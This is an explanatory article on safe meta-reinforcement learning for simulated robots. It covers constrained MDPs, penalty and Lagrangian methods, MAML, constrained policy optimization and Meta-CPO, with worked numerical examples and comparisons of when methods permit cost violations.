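# Safe meta-reinforcement learning: adapting to new tasks under cost limits

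## What is safe meta-reinforcement learning?

Safe meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience, while keeping some measured harm within a limit. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. An ordinary agent starts from nothing on each new task and usually needs a great deal of trial and error. Meta-reinforcement learning, or "learning to learn", moves most of this effort into an earlier phase of training on a family of tasks. The safe version adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm and which the agent has to keep low even when a higher cost would bring more reward.

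*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) illustrates the purpose of meta-reinforcement learning with a robot chef. Kitchens differ in layout and appliances, so the robot must learn something new in each home. Learning from scratch there would be slow, and it would be dangerous because behaviour early in training is close to random. A manufacturer could instead train the robot in many kitchens, in simulation or under supervision, so that it can adapt to an unfamiliar one within a few attempts. Beck and colleagues call this an aspiration. Research on safe meta-reinforcement learning mostly uses simulated robots and small grid worlds.

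### A running robot with a speed limit

A common test case is HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged robot that runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, gave this robot a target speed drawn at random between 0 and 3, and a speed limit of 1.5 that applied whatever the target was. At each small time step the controller reads the state of the robot, such as its joint angles and speeds, and picks an action, the forces at the joints. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, in practice a neural network. The *reward* at each step is

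$$r = -|v - v^\star| - 0.05\,\|u\|^2,$$

where $v$ is the actual speed, $v^\star$ the target and $u$ the action. The robot therefore does best when it matches the target without wasting effort.

The *cost* can be as simple as 1 for every step in which the robot exceeds the limit and 0 for every other step. The total cost over an episode (one run from start to finish) is then the number of unsafe steps, which Li and colleagues report as their measure of safety. A *cost budget* is the highest expected total that the designer will accept. Li and colleagues aim for no unsafe steps, but another designer might allow an average of ten per episode.

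A *task* is an environment with its own physics, reward, cost function and cost budget, so each new target speed makes a new task. When the target is 1.0, the policy with the highest reward is also safe. When the target is 2.5, a robot that runs at 2.5 meets the target but breaks the limit at every step, while one that holds 1.5 stays safe but loses one unit of reward per step. The agent isn't given the target, so it has to work out from the rewards which kind of task it is in and then decide how fast it may run. Li and colleagues trained on 100 target speeds and tested on 30.

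### The constrained Markov decision process

Most papers in the field describe a task as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a table of probabilities for the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a budget $d$. For any policy $\pi$, the expected total reward and the expected total cost are

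$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over runs, since both the policy and the environment may be random. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

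Discounting changes what a budget means. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to at most 100 however long the robot runs, so a discounted budget of 10 lets it exceed the speed limit in a tenth of its steps indefinitely. Papers that use fixed-length episodes often omit the discount. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add up the costs of an episode, so if each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the budget is the number of unsafe steps allowed. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, use a different notation, reversing the sign and requiring the expected total to be at least zero.

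A policy is *feasible* for a task if its expected total cost is within that task's budget, and its *safety margin* is the amount left over. A policy with an expected cost of 7 under a budget of 10 has a margin of 3. Feasibility depends on the task as well as the policy, so a policy that safely holds a speed of 1.5 in one task is infeasible in another where the limit is 1.2.

A widely used way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a penalty, which is the Lagrangian approach. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, which for a single cost is

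$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of the cost penalty. Training alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and updating $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\}$, where $J_c(\pi)$ is the policy's measured cost, $d$ is the cost limit, and $\eta$ is a step size. With a limit of 10 and $\eta = 0.01$, a measured cost of 30 raises $\lambda$ by 0.2, and a cost of 4 on the next round lowers it by 0.06. The limit affects the policy only through $\lambda$, so policies can exceed it during training, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as intrinsic to this kind of alternating training. Constrained policy optimization (2017) instead includes the cost limit in each policy update.

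### A limit on the average and a limit at every step

The CMDP limits the average cost across episodes, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still have some very unsafe episodes. Suppose the running robot has episodes of 200 steps and a budget of 10 unsafe steps per episode. One policy stays under the speed limit in 95 of 100 episodes and exceeds it for 160 steps in each of the other five. Its average cost is $5 \times 160 / 100 = 8$, so it is feasible with a margin of 2. Another policy exceeds the speed limit for exactly 8 steps in every episode. The two policies have the same expected cost, so the CMDP constraint does not distinguish between them.

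A *state-wise constraint* removes this freedom. In the version that Zhao and colleagues set out, the cost of every single transition must stay below a threshold $w$:

$$c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ of every run}.$$

Both policies above fail this test. Zhao and colleagues argue that many real limits have this form. A car must not collide at any moment, however careful it has been so far, and a robot holding a glass may let go only above a stable surface, because a drop can't be undone. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier safe meta-reinforcement learning, most of which uses the CMDP. The criticism is strongest when a single violation causes the harm. A limit on the expected total cost describes harms that build up gradually, such as wear on a motor, reasonably well.

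The stricter requirement can be written as a CMDP. *FISAR* (2020), a paper on safe policy updates, does this by setting the cost to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, removing the discount, and setting the budget to zero. Because costs are never negative, they can average zero only if practically every run has no violations. No policy can then have a safety margin, since the total cost cannot fall below zero. This matters because some theoretical guarantees assume a margin. Ni and Kamgarpour, for example, assume that some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin on every task in the family. Perfect state-wise safety may also be impossible for an agent that does not yet know its task, and Li and colleagues require the constraint to hold at all times with high probability.

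### Training across a family of tasks

In meta-reinforcement learning, the designer draws tasks from a probability distribution called the *task distribution*, written $p(\mathcal{M})$. The tasks usually share the same states and actions but differ in their rewards, physics or, in the safe version, costs. Task $i$ has its own functions $J_{r,i}$ and $J_{c,i}$ and its own budget $d_i$. Ni and Kamgarpour mention surface friction and joint damping as properties that designers vary over continuous ranges, which gives an unlimited supply of tasks.

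In *meta-training* the agent practises on many tasks from this distribution and produces a *meta-policy*, the policy it will start from on any new task. In the *meta-test* it faces a task it has not seen and adjusts its behaviour to that task, which is called *adaptation*. In Ni and Kamgarpour's setting, meta-training happens in a simulator, where violations harm nobody and the agent may try any action in any state. The meta-test represents the real world, where the agent can only run a policy from the start of the task and observe what happens, and every run must respect the limit.

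Beck and colleagues point out that meta-training needs much more data than ordinary training on one task, and that it fits the agent to the tasks it trained on, which may make it worse at others. Meta-training is worthwhile when the agent will have to adapt often, or when experience on the new task is expensive or dangerous to collect.

The method that shaped much of the later work is model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced for neural networks in general. MAML looks for starting weights $\theta$ from which a small amount of ordinary learning goes a long way. On task $i$ the agent runs its initial policy $\pi_\theta$, estimates how the reward would change with the weights, and takes a step uphill:

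$$\theta_i' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{r,i}(\pi_\theta).$$

This is the inner update, and $\alpha$ is its step size. The agent then runs the adapted policy $\pi_{\theta_i'}$ to see how well the step worked. The outer update, with step size $\beta$, changes the starting weights so that the adapted policies do better across a batch of tasks:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i J_{r,i}(\pi_{\theta_i'}).$$

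Meta-training repeats the inner and outer updates many times, while the meta-test uses only the inner update. The outer gradient takes a lot of computation because $\theta_i'$ depends on $\theta$, so the calculation has to differentiate through the inner step.

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on the simulated cheetah with target speeds between 0 and 2. The meta-trained policy could adjust to a new speed after one inner update and kept improving with more. A policy pretrained on all the tasks together adapted much more slowly, and in some experiments this pretraining was worse than starting from random weights. Neither of MAML's update formulas contains a cost. Cho and Sun (2023) later added cost limits to both updates in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*.

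An agent can also adapt without changing its weights. It can keep a *belief*, a probability for each task it might be in, and update it after every observation and choose actions based on it. Or it can feed its whole history of states, actions, rewards and costs into a fixed network that learned during meta-training to act differently as the history grows.

### Why ordinary meta-reinforcement learning is unsafe on a new task

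All these forms of adaptation need data from the new task, and the agent has to act to get it. In the cheetah experiments of Finn and colleagues, one inner update used 20 episodes of 200 steps, so the robot ran for 4,000 steps under a policy that had no information about the task. MAML does little to make that policy behave well, because meta-training usually scores only the policy produced by the last update. Beck and colleagues note more generally that if the early episodes do not count, the agent learns to take more risks in them, since risky exploration can be informative and bad outcomes are not penalized.

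Part of the danger comes from leaving cost out of the training objective, and adding a cost term can reduce it. Li and colleagues tested PEARL, a standard belief-based method from 2019 that has no cost term, on their robot with the fixed speed limit. It earned high rewards but violated the limit severely. When they added a Lagrangian penalty, violations fell but stayed well above zero. The comparison covers two sets of tasks on one simulated robot, with three training runs per method, so it is modest evidence about penalties in general.

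Safe adaptation is harder when the cost itself is unknown, because the direct way to find a limit is to exceed it. In the locomotion tasks that Kwon and colleagues use, the speed limit differs from task to task and the agent cannot see it. In their navigation tasks, the agent cannot sense a hazard until it touches one. For example, a robot might earn reward for speed under a hidden limit that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3. If it tries a speed of 2, it breaks the limit on half of all tasks. If it keeps to 1, it is safe on every task, but it learns nothing about the limit and gives up most of the reward on tasks that would have allowed 3.

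Training under a cost limit on one task does not solve this. Cho and Sun warn that a policy which is safe on the tasks it trained on is likely to violate the limits of others. Nor is it enough for the agent to end up safe, because, as Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, stress, an agent that learns at test time can do harm while it is still learning. They ask for the expected cost to stay within the budget in every test episode. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, place a similar demand on adaptation by weight updates. If $\pi_0$ is the meta-policy and $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ are the policies that the agent runs as it adapts to task $i$, then

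$$J_{c,i}(\pi_k) \le d_i \quad \text{for every } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

This property is called *anytime safety*. It is difficult to guarantee at $k = 0$ because the agent has no data from the new task, so the meta-policy must already be feasible for whichever task comes up.

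## When may the agent break the limit: in training, while adapting, or never?

Researchers apply the cost limit at different stages, so two methods can both count as safe even though one breaks the limit many thousands of times along the way. An agent can break it during meta-training, while it practises on many tasks. On a new task, it can break the limit in the first rollouts, when the meta-policy acts with no data from that task, under an intermediate policy partway through adaptation, or under the final policy, which stays in use afterwards. A rollout is one run of a policy, usually a single episode. Some agents have no separate training phase and meet one real task after another for as long as they operate, so all of their violations happen in the real world, including those from when they have learned almost nothing.

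Suppose a robot with a budget of 10 adapts through four policies with expected costs of 9, 13, 11 and 7. The meta-policy and the final policy are feasible and the average is exactly 10, but the two policies in between exceed the budget. Anytime safety would rule this out, but a guarantee for the final policy or a limit on the average would not. Cho and Sun guarantee a feasible policy at the end of adaptation but, as Ni and Kamgarpour point out, do not address the exploration that leads to it. According to *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* (2024), faster variants of MAML typically leave safety out when they learn the starting weights, as MAML itself does.

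### Violations in a simulator

Simulated violations harm nobody and can be useful. To find one policy that is feasible on every training task, Xu and Zhu repeatedly correct the current policy on the task where it exceeds the limit most. The procedure depends on running policies that break the limit, because their violations show which task to correct on next.

Training also requires too many tasks to be done on real hardware. In its first round, Ni and Kamgarpour's training algorithm draws $\ln^2(\delta)/\delta^2$ tasks, where $\delta$ controls the probability of error. At $\delta = 0.01$ that is about 212,000 tasks. The algorithm then reduces these to a smaller representative set and learns a near-optimal policy for each task in it. These policies may slightly exceed the limit even on their own tasks, since safety at test time comes from a separate policy that is feasible on all the tasks.

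This tolerance makes sense only if the real tasks resemble the simulated ones. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) present *MESA*, a method that learns to predict the risk of a violation. They write that falling battery voltage and worn actuators can greatly change which behaviour is safe, often without any immediate sign that the robot could observe. If the simulator leaves out such changes, meta-training may produce a policy that stays within the cost limit only in simulation. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the test task comes from the training distribution and leave shifts in that distribution to future work.

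Violations during training cannot be excused when no adequate simulator exists and the agent has to train on physical machines, because they do the same damage as violations at any other time. The designer can instead train the agent on records of past behaviour, or let it learn on real tasks under a limit that applies from the first step.

### Training from logs

Offline training avoids new violations because the agent learns from logged transitions without acting. Each transition records a state, an action, the resulting cost and the next state. Luo and colleagues suggest that accident logs from earlier robots could supply such data. *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) also trains the agent offline, then adapts it to the new task online.

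The logs must already contain unsafe behaviour. A robot that has seen only careful driving has no evidence of how close to a wall is too close. Luo and colleagues point out that an agent needs enough unsafe examples to learn what to avoid, but behaves unsafely each time it produces one itself. Their own training data consist largely of violations, which makes the agent pessimistic about risk when it starts on a new task. Ordinary operating records probably contain too few violations. *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (2021) notes that unsafe records are rare in the data because violations have such serious consequences.

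Logs can also lack examples of the right response. Kwon and colleagues train a network to imitate logs of an agent at work, so it can learn only the behaviour they contain. Logs recorded under one fixed budget don't show how to act when the starting budget is small. They therefore built a teacher that explores less when it has less budget left, and recorded it under many budgets. The imitation causes no violations, but the teacher had to act in the simulated training tasks, and the weaker version of the teacher exceeded the budget more often than the stronger one.

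Offline training still leaves some risk on the new task. Before deployment, MESA requires a dataset from the new environment, 10 to 100 times smaller than the training datasets. Someone or something must act in that environment to collect the data, and takes on part of the risk of the first rollouts.

### What each method allows

*A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average violation across a series of tasks. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) describes a controller that learns features of the dynamics offline and updates confidence sets for them while it acts. *All-Time Safety and Sample-Efficient Meta Update for Online Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xu and Zhu, 2025) considers a robot that learns across real tasks without a separate training phase.

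In the table, "permits" means the method allows violations at that point. "Targets" means it aims to keep the cost within the limit but does not guarantee this for the trained agent. "Bounds average" means it limits only an average across tasks. "Forbids" means it is designed to prevent violations at that point, under its own assumptions and often only with high probability.

| Method | Meta-training | First rollouts | Intermediate policies | Final policy | Lifelong sequence |
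|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | Targets | Bounds average | Permits | Forbids | Not covered |
| Khattar and colleagues | No separate phase | Permits on single tasks | Permits on single tasks | Permits on single tasks | Bounds average |
| Xu and Zhu | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Not covered |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Not covered |
| Li and colleagues | Permits | Targets | Targets | Targets | Not covered |
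| Moeini and colleagues | Permits | Targets | Targets | Targets | Not covered |
| Kwon and colleagues | Permits, by the teacher | Targets | Targets | Targets | Not covered |
| Luo and colleagues | Learns from logs | Targets | Targets | Targets | Not covered |
| *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* | Learns offline | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Not covered |
| Yuan and colleagues | No separate phase | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

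The same word can describe limits of different strictness. Xu and Zhu and Ni and Kamgarpour limit the expected cost of each policy, while Yuan and colleagues restrict individual actions and Li and colleagues want every visited state to be safe. Xu and Zhu's entries apply only to the strict setting of their method, which gives up some reward for safety. Ni and Kamgarpour say that Xu and Zhu's guarantee assumes the agent knows the test task.

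The columns fit some methods only loosely. In Li and colleagues' formulation, each episode begins a new task and the agent adapts within that episode, so the three middle columns describe early and late steps of the same episode. Kwon and colleagues add a penalty that increases only after an episode has gone over budget. The penalty starts at zero on every new deployment, so it cannot correct the first episode.

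### Learning on real tasks from the start

Most of these methods assume that each task is drawn independently from the task distribution. A robot in continuous use usually meets tasks in some order, and Yuan and colleagues model this order as a Markov process, in which the probability of the next task depends only on the current one. For example, a delivery robot might work on dry floors on some days and wet floors on others. If each day's surface matches the previous day's with probability 0.9, the robot sees both surfaces equally often in the long run. Starting weights chosen for an even mixture may suit neither surface well, while weights chosen for the previous day's surface will be suitable on about nine days in ten.

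Yuan and colleagues turn this choice into a second reinforcement learning problem above the ordinary one. Its state is the current task, and its action is the set of starting weights (the meta-parameter) for the next task. A natural reward is the robot's performance on that next task. If the weights have no influence on which task comes next, as with the weather, the best choice after task $i$ is

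$$\theta^\ast(i) = \arg\max_\theta \sum_j P(j \mid i)\, J_{r,j}(\pi_{\theta_j'}),$$

where $P(j \mid i)$ is the probability that task $j$ follows task $i$, and $\theta_j'$ are the weights after the robot has adapted from $\theta$ to task $j$. MAML, by comparison, uses a single $\theta$ for every task.

Data are scarce at this upper level because a whole task yields only one example of a choice and its result. Yuan and colleagues therefore use an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from experience gathered under earlier versions of its policy. The robot can reuse experience from old tasks and doesn't need new ones for every update. The researchers call the complete method masked Follow-the-Last-Parameter-Policy.

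The "masked" part keeps the robot safe while the starting weights are still poor. A masking function sits on top of the learned policy and reduces the probability of unsafe actions to a very small value. In its simplest form, such a mask multiplies each action's probability by a factor $m(s,a)$ and rescales the result:

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} m(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

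Frozen Lake, one of the test environments, is a grid of ice with holes in it. An untrained agent next to a hole might choose each of the four directions with probability 0.25. If the mask multiplies the probability of moving into the hole by 0.0001 and the others by 1, the chance of that move falls to about 1 in 30,000 after rescaling. This simple mask is less effective when the learned policy gives the unsafe move a very high probability. For example, a probability of 0.9999 only falls to about 0.5. A mask that caps the probability of unsafe actions under any policy avoids this problem, so the agent can act safely before it has learned good starting weights.

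Masking keeps the agent safe only if the mask is correct. The mask has to rule out unsafe actions before the agent tries them, using a map, a model of the dynamics or a rule from the designer. In Frozen Lake, a map of the holes would be enough, at least if the agent never slips. Unsafe actions are harder to identify for a legged robot, because an action that is harmless now can make a fall unavoidable a few steps later. Masking also requires that a safe action exists, and a robot that is already falling may have none. The upper-level problem also requires the agent to identify its current task, because that task is the problem's input.

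Even a small risk adds up. If an agent has a 1 in 30,000 chance of falling in at each step next to a hole, it will fall in once every 30,000 such steps on average. That may be acceptable for one short task, but a lifelong agent keeps taking steps, so the designer has to set the probability based on the agent's whole lifetime.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake and on three simulated bodies: Half Cheetah, the one-legged Hopper, and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up. One baseline was Meta-SRL, Khattar and colleagues' approach. The others were variants of FTML, which looks for the starting weights that would have worked best on all tasks so far, and of SAILR, which switches to a backup policy when an action looks too risky. Together, the baselines cover both parts of the method, choosing starting weights and protecting against unsafe actions. Yuan and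 colleagues intend the method for physical agents such as mobile robots, but all four test environments are simulations, so it remains unclear whether a designer could build a reliable mask for a real machine.

An agent that keeps learning new tasks can also lose safe behaviour, because each update can overwrite what it learned on old ones. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) studies this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, under soft constraints, which allow some violations in exchange for adaptation. The paper explains that a hard constraint would require the agent never to forget safety-critical behaviour. A mask outside the learned weights is one way to avoid this requirement, provided it is still correct when an old task returns.

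*SafeAdapt* (2026) enforces safety by restricting the policy's weights. For each task, the method searches for a region of weights in which every policy is safe, meaning that its preferred action is safe in any state that has unsafe actions. An update that stays inside the region keeps the policy safe on the old task without a run-time filter. The agent loses some freedom to adapt, because staying safe on several tasks requires keeping its weights where all their regions overlap, and the overlap can only shrink as tasks are added.

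A designer who controls the order of tasks can reduce the danger by putting the less risky ones first. In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig, Sharma and colleagues (2024) train an agent on increasingly risky tasks. On each task, a hand-designed monitor tracks a safety rule and adjusts the agent's reward accordingly, and the agent carries the caution it learns into the next task. Omi and colleagues report close to the minimum number of violations, so the agent still breaks some limits as it learns. The approach suits a planned course of training better than it suits a robot that must take tasks as they come.

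## How are cost limits built into gradient-based adaptation?

The simplest way to make MAML account for costs is to subtract a cost penalty from the reward in both its inner and outer updates. Meta-CPO (Cho and Sun, 2024) and C-MAML (Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues, *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement*, 2024) instead build the cost limit into the updates.

### MAML with a penalty

With a penalty, the inner update on task $i$ becomes

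$$\theta_i' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\big[J_{r,i}(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\,J_{c,i}(\pi_\theta)\big],$$

and the outer update uses the same penalized score for the adapted policies. The designer picks the weight $\lambda$ before meta-training. The budget does not appear in the formula, and writing the penalty as $\lambda(J_{c,i} - d_i)$ would not bring it in, because $d_i$ is a constant and vanishes from the gradient. A robot with a budget of 5 therefore takes the same step as one with a budget of 50.

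The designer can only enforce the budget indirectly, by tuning $\lambda$ until the expected cost meets it, and the right value differs between tasks. Suppose a robot's policy has one parameter, its speed $x$, and earns an expected reward of $6x - x^2$ on any floor. The expected cost is $x$ on a dry floor and $4x$ on a slippery one, with a budget of 2 on both. At $\lambda = 2$, the best speed on the dry floor is 2, exactly on budget, but the penalty on the slippery floor makes standing still optimal. At $\lambda = 1.25$, the robot moves at 0.5 on the slippery floor, again exactly on budget, but at 2.375 on the dry floor, almost a fifth over budget. Any weight large enough to keep the robot within budget on the dry floor makes it stand still on the slippery one.

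Fixed penalty weights are hard to tune even for a single task. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and incurred very large costs. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) also reports that penalty weights need careful tuning and that constraints usually work better. A constraint affects learning only when the policy violates it, whereas a penalty always competes with the reward. However, very strict constraints restrict exploration and slow learning, according to the same paper.

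The Lagrangian approach adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ during training, but $\lambda$ may need many rounds to reach the right value, so an agent that adapts in a handful of updates may finish before it does.

### How constrained policy optimization takes a step

Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, is the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed for a single task, and it includes the budget in every update. Each round begins with the agent running its current policy $\pi_k$ for some episodes. From these it must predict the cost of policies that it has not run. CPO makes the prediction with the cost *advantage* $A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$, which is the extra cost to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi_k$ afterwards, compared with following $\pi_k$ throughout. The predicted cost of a new policy $\pi$ is

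$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

This average uses states from the old policy and actions from the new one. The prediction is good while the two policies are similar and gets worse as they diverge, since the new policy will reach states that the old one seldom visited. CPO therefore considers only policies close to the current one, a neighbourhood called the *trust region*.

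For a neural network with thousands of weights, even this restricted problem takes too much computation, so CPO replaces the predicted reward and cost with straight-line approximations around the current weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the reward, $b$ the gradient of the cost, and $\Delta$ the change in the weights. The update solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k) - d + b^\top\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta \le \delta.$$

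The first constraint keeps the current cost plus its predicted change within the budget. The second defines the trust region. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's action probabilities, so $\delta$ limits the change in behaviour.

For example, suppose a policy has two weights, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.5$, so a step can have length at most 1. Let the reward gradient be $g = (3, 4)$ and the cost gradient be $b = (0, 10)$, with a current cost of 4 and a budget of 10. Without a cost limit, the best step is $(0.6, 0.8)$, in the direction of the reward gradient. It gains 5 units of reward but raises the predicted cost to 12. The cost constraint caps the second component at 0.6, and the trust region then limits the first to 0.8. The constrained step $(0.8, 0.6)$ gains 4.8 units of reward and raises the predicted cost to 10, which is exactly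 the budget.

CPO finds such a step by computing a multiplier for each constraint. In the example, the multiplier on the cost is 0.175, so raising the budget by one unit would increase the reward by about 0.175 units. The multiplier has the same role as the penalty weight $\lambda$, but CPO recalculates it at every update from the current cost, budget and gradients.

If the policy is already far over budget, no step inside the trust region may be enough to bring it back. In the example, one step can cut the cost by at most 10, so a policy with a cost of 25 cannot reach the budget in one update. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a *recovery step*, which cuts the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows:

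$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

The cost falls to 15, and the next update can reach 10.

The straight-line approximation can be wrong within a single step. Suppose the full prediction for the original example curves upwards, so the predicted cost is $4 + 10\Delta_2 + 5\Delta_2^2$. The step $(0.8, 0.6)$ then has a predicted cost of 11.8, not the 10 given by the straight-line approximation. To catch such errors, CPO finishes each update with a *backtracking line search*, which checks the proposed step against the full prediction and shortens it until it satisfies the cost limit and the trust region. Halving the step to $(0.4, 0.3)$ reduces the predicted cost to 7.45.

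Achiam and colleagues proved how far the cost can exceed the budget after one update, if CPO solves the problem exactly and without the straight-line approximations:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the possible excess is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If an unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07.

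In practice, CPO did much better than this worst case. Achiam and colleagues tested it in simulation on a point-shaped robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. As a precaution, they limited the sum of the cost and a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. CPO quickly brought this sum to the limit and kept it close. A Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. With that method, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

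### Meta-CPO: constrained steps inside and outside

Finn and colleagues used an ordinary gradient step for MAML's inner update and a trust-region step without a cost limit for the outer one. Cho and Sun use CPO for both. In each round of meta-training they draw five tasks. On each task the agent runs the meta-policy, takes a CPO step, runs the resulting policy, and repeats this until it has taken five steps. The outer CPO step then changes the starting weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward of the adapted policies, subject to a limit on their average cost.

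The outer step has to know how the adapted weights respond when the starting weights change. MAML's adapted weights come from an explicit formula, which standard software can differentiate. Those of Meta-CPO are the solution of an optimization problem, so Cho and Sun differentiate the equations that hold at the solution, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. For a CPO step that uses up both the budget and the trust region, they are

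$$g - \nu b - \mu H\Delta = 0, \qquad J_c(\pi_\theta) - d + b^\top\Delta = 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta = \delta,$$

where $\nu$ and $\mu$ are the two multipliers. In the example with two weights, $\nu = 0.175$ and $\mu = 3.75$. The equations must still hold after a small change in $\theta$. Differentiating them therefore gives a set of linear equations for the changes in $\Delta$, $\nu$ and $\mu$. If a constraint has slack, its multiplier is zero and it drops out.

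The example is simple enough to differentiate by hand. Raise the second starting weight by a small amount $e$ and keep the gradients fixed. The starting cost rises by $10e$, so the constraint now caps the second component of the step at $0.6 - e$. The adapted second weight, which is the starting value plus the step, stays where it was. The shorter second component frees some of the trust region, and the first component grows by about $0.75e$. Together with the effect of the first starting weight, which simply carries over, this gives

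$$\frac{d\theta'}{d\theta} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To get the outer gradient, Meta-CPO multiplies the transpose of this matrix by the reward gradient at the adapted policy. If the reward gradient is still $(3, 4)$, the result is $(3,\ 2.25)$. If the budget had slack, the matrix would be the identity and the outer gradient would be $(3, 4)$. The constraint reduces the second component from 4 to 2.25 because the budget cancels the direct gain from raising the second weight and leaves only the indirect gain. A full calculation also accounts for how $g$, $b$ and $H$ change with $\theta$, and it multiplies five such matrices, one for each inner step.

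Cho and Sun do this with cvxpylayers, a software package for differentiating through convex optimization problems. The package handles only a limited number of parameters, so the policy networks have two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units. It also rules out the shortcuts that let CPO avoid storing and inverting $H$, a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. Cho and Sun therefore replace $H$ with the identity matrix, which limits the Euclidean distance between old and new weights. Weight changes of the same size can affect behaviour very differently, and Cho and Sun acknowledge that the substitution can undermine the guarantee of steady improvement. They take several inner steps partly to compensate. They also report unstable performance on high-dimensional tasks.

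### What Meta-CPO achieved

The experiments use three simulated environments from Safety Gym, a standard set of navigation tasks. In Point-Circle, a simple robot earns reward for running in a circle but must stay between two walls. In Car-Circle-Hazard, a car-like robot has the same task but must also avoid hazards. In Point-Button, the robot must touch one goal button without touching other buttons or entering hazards. The robot can pass through walls and hazards, but doing so incurs a cost. Cho and Sun drew the test tasks from different ranges than the training tasks, and in one environment they also halved the cost limit.

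| Environment | Property | Meta-training | Meta-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Circle radius | 1.0–1.5 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Point-Circle | Wall distance, relative to radius | 0.65–0.75 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Circle radius | 0.7–1.0 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Number of hazards | 3–7 | 7–12 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Cost budget | 10 | 5 |
| Point-Button | Number of buttons and of hazards | 3–6 each | 6–10 each |
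| Point-Button | Range in which objects appear | 1.75–2.0 | 2.5–3.0 |

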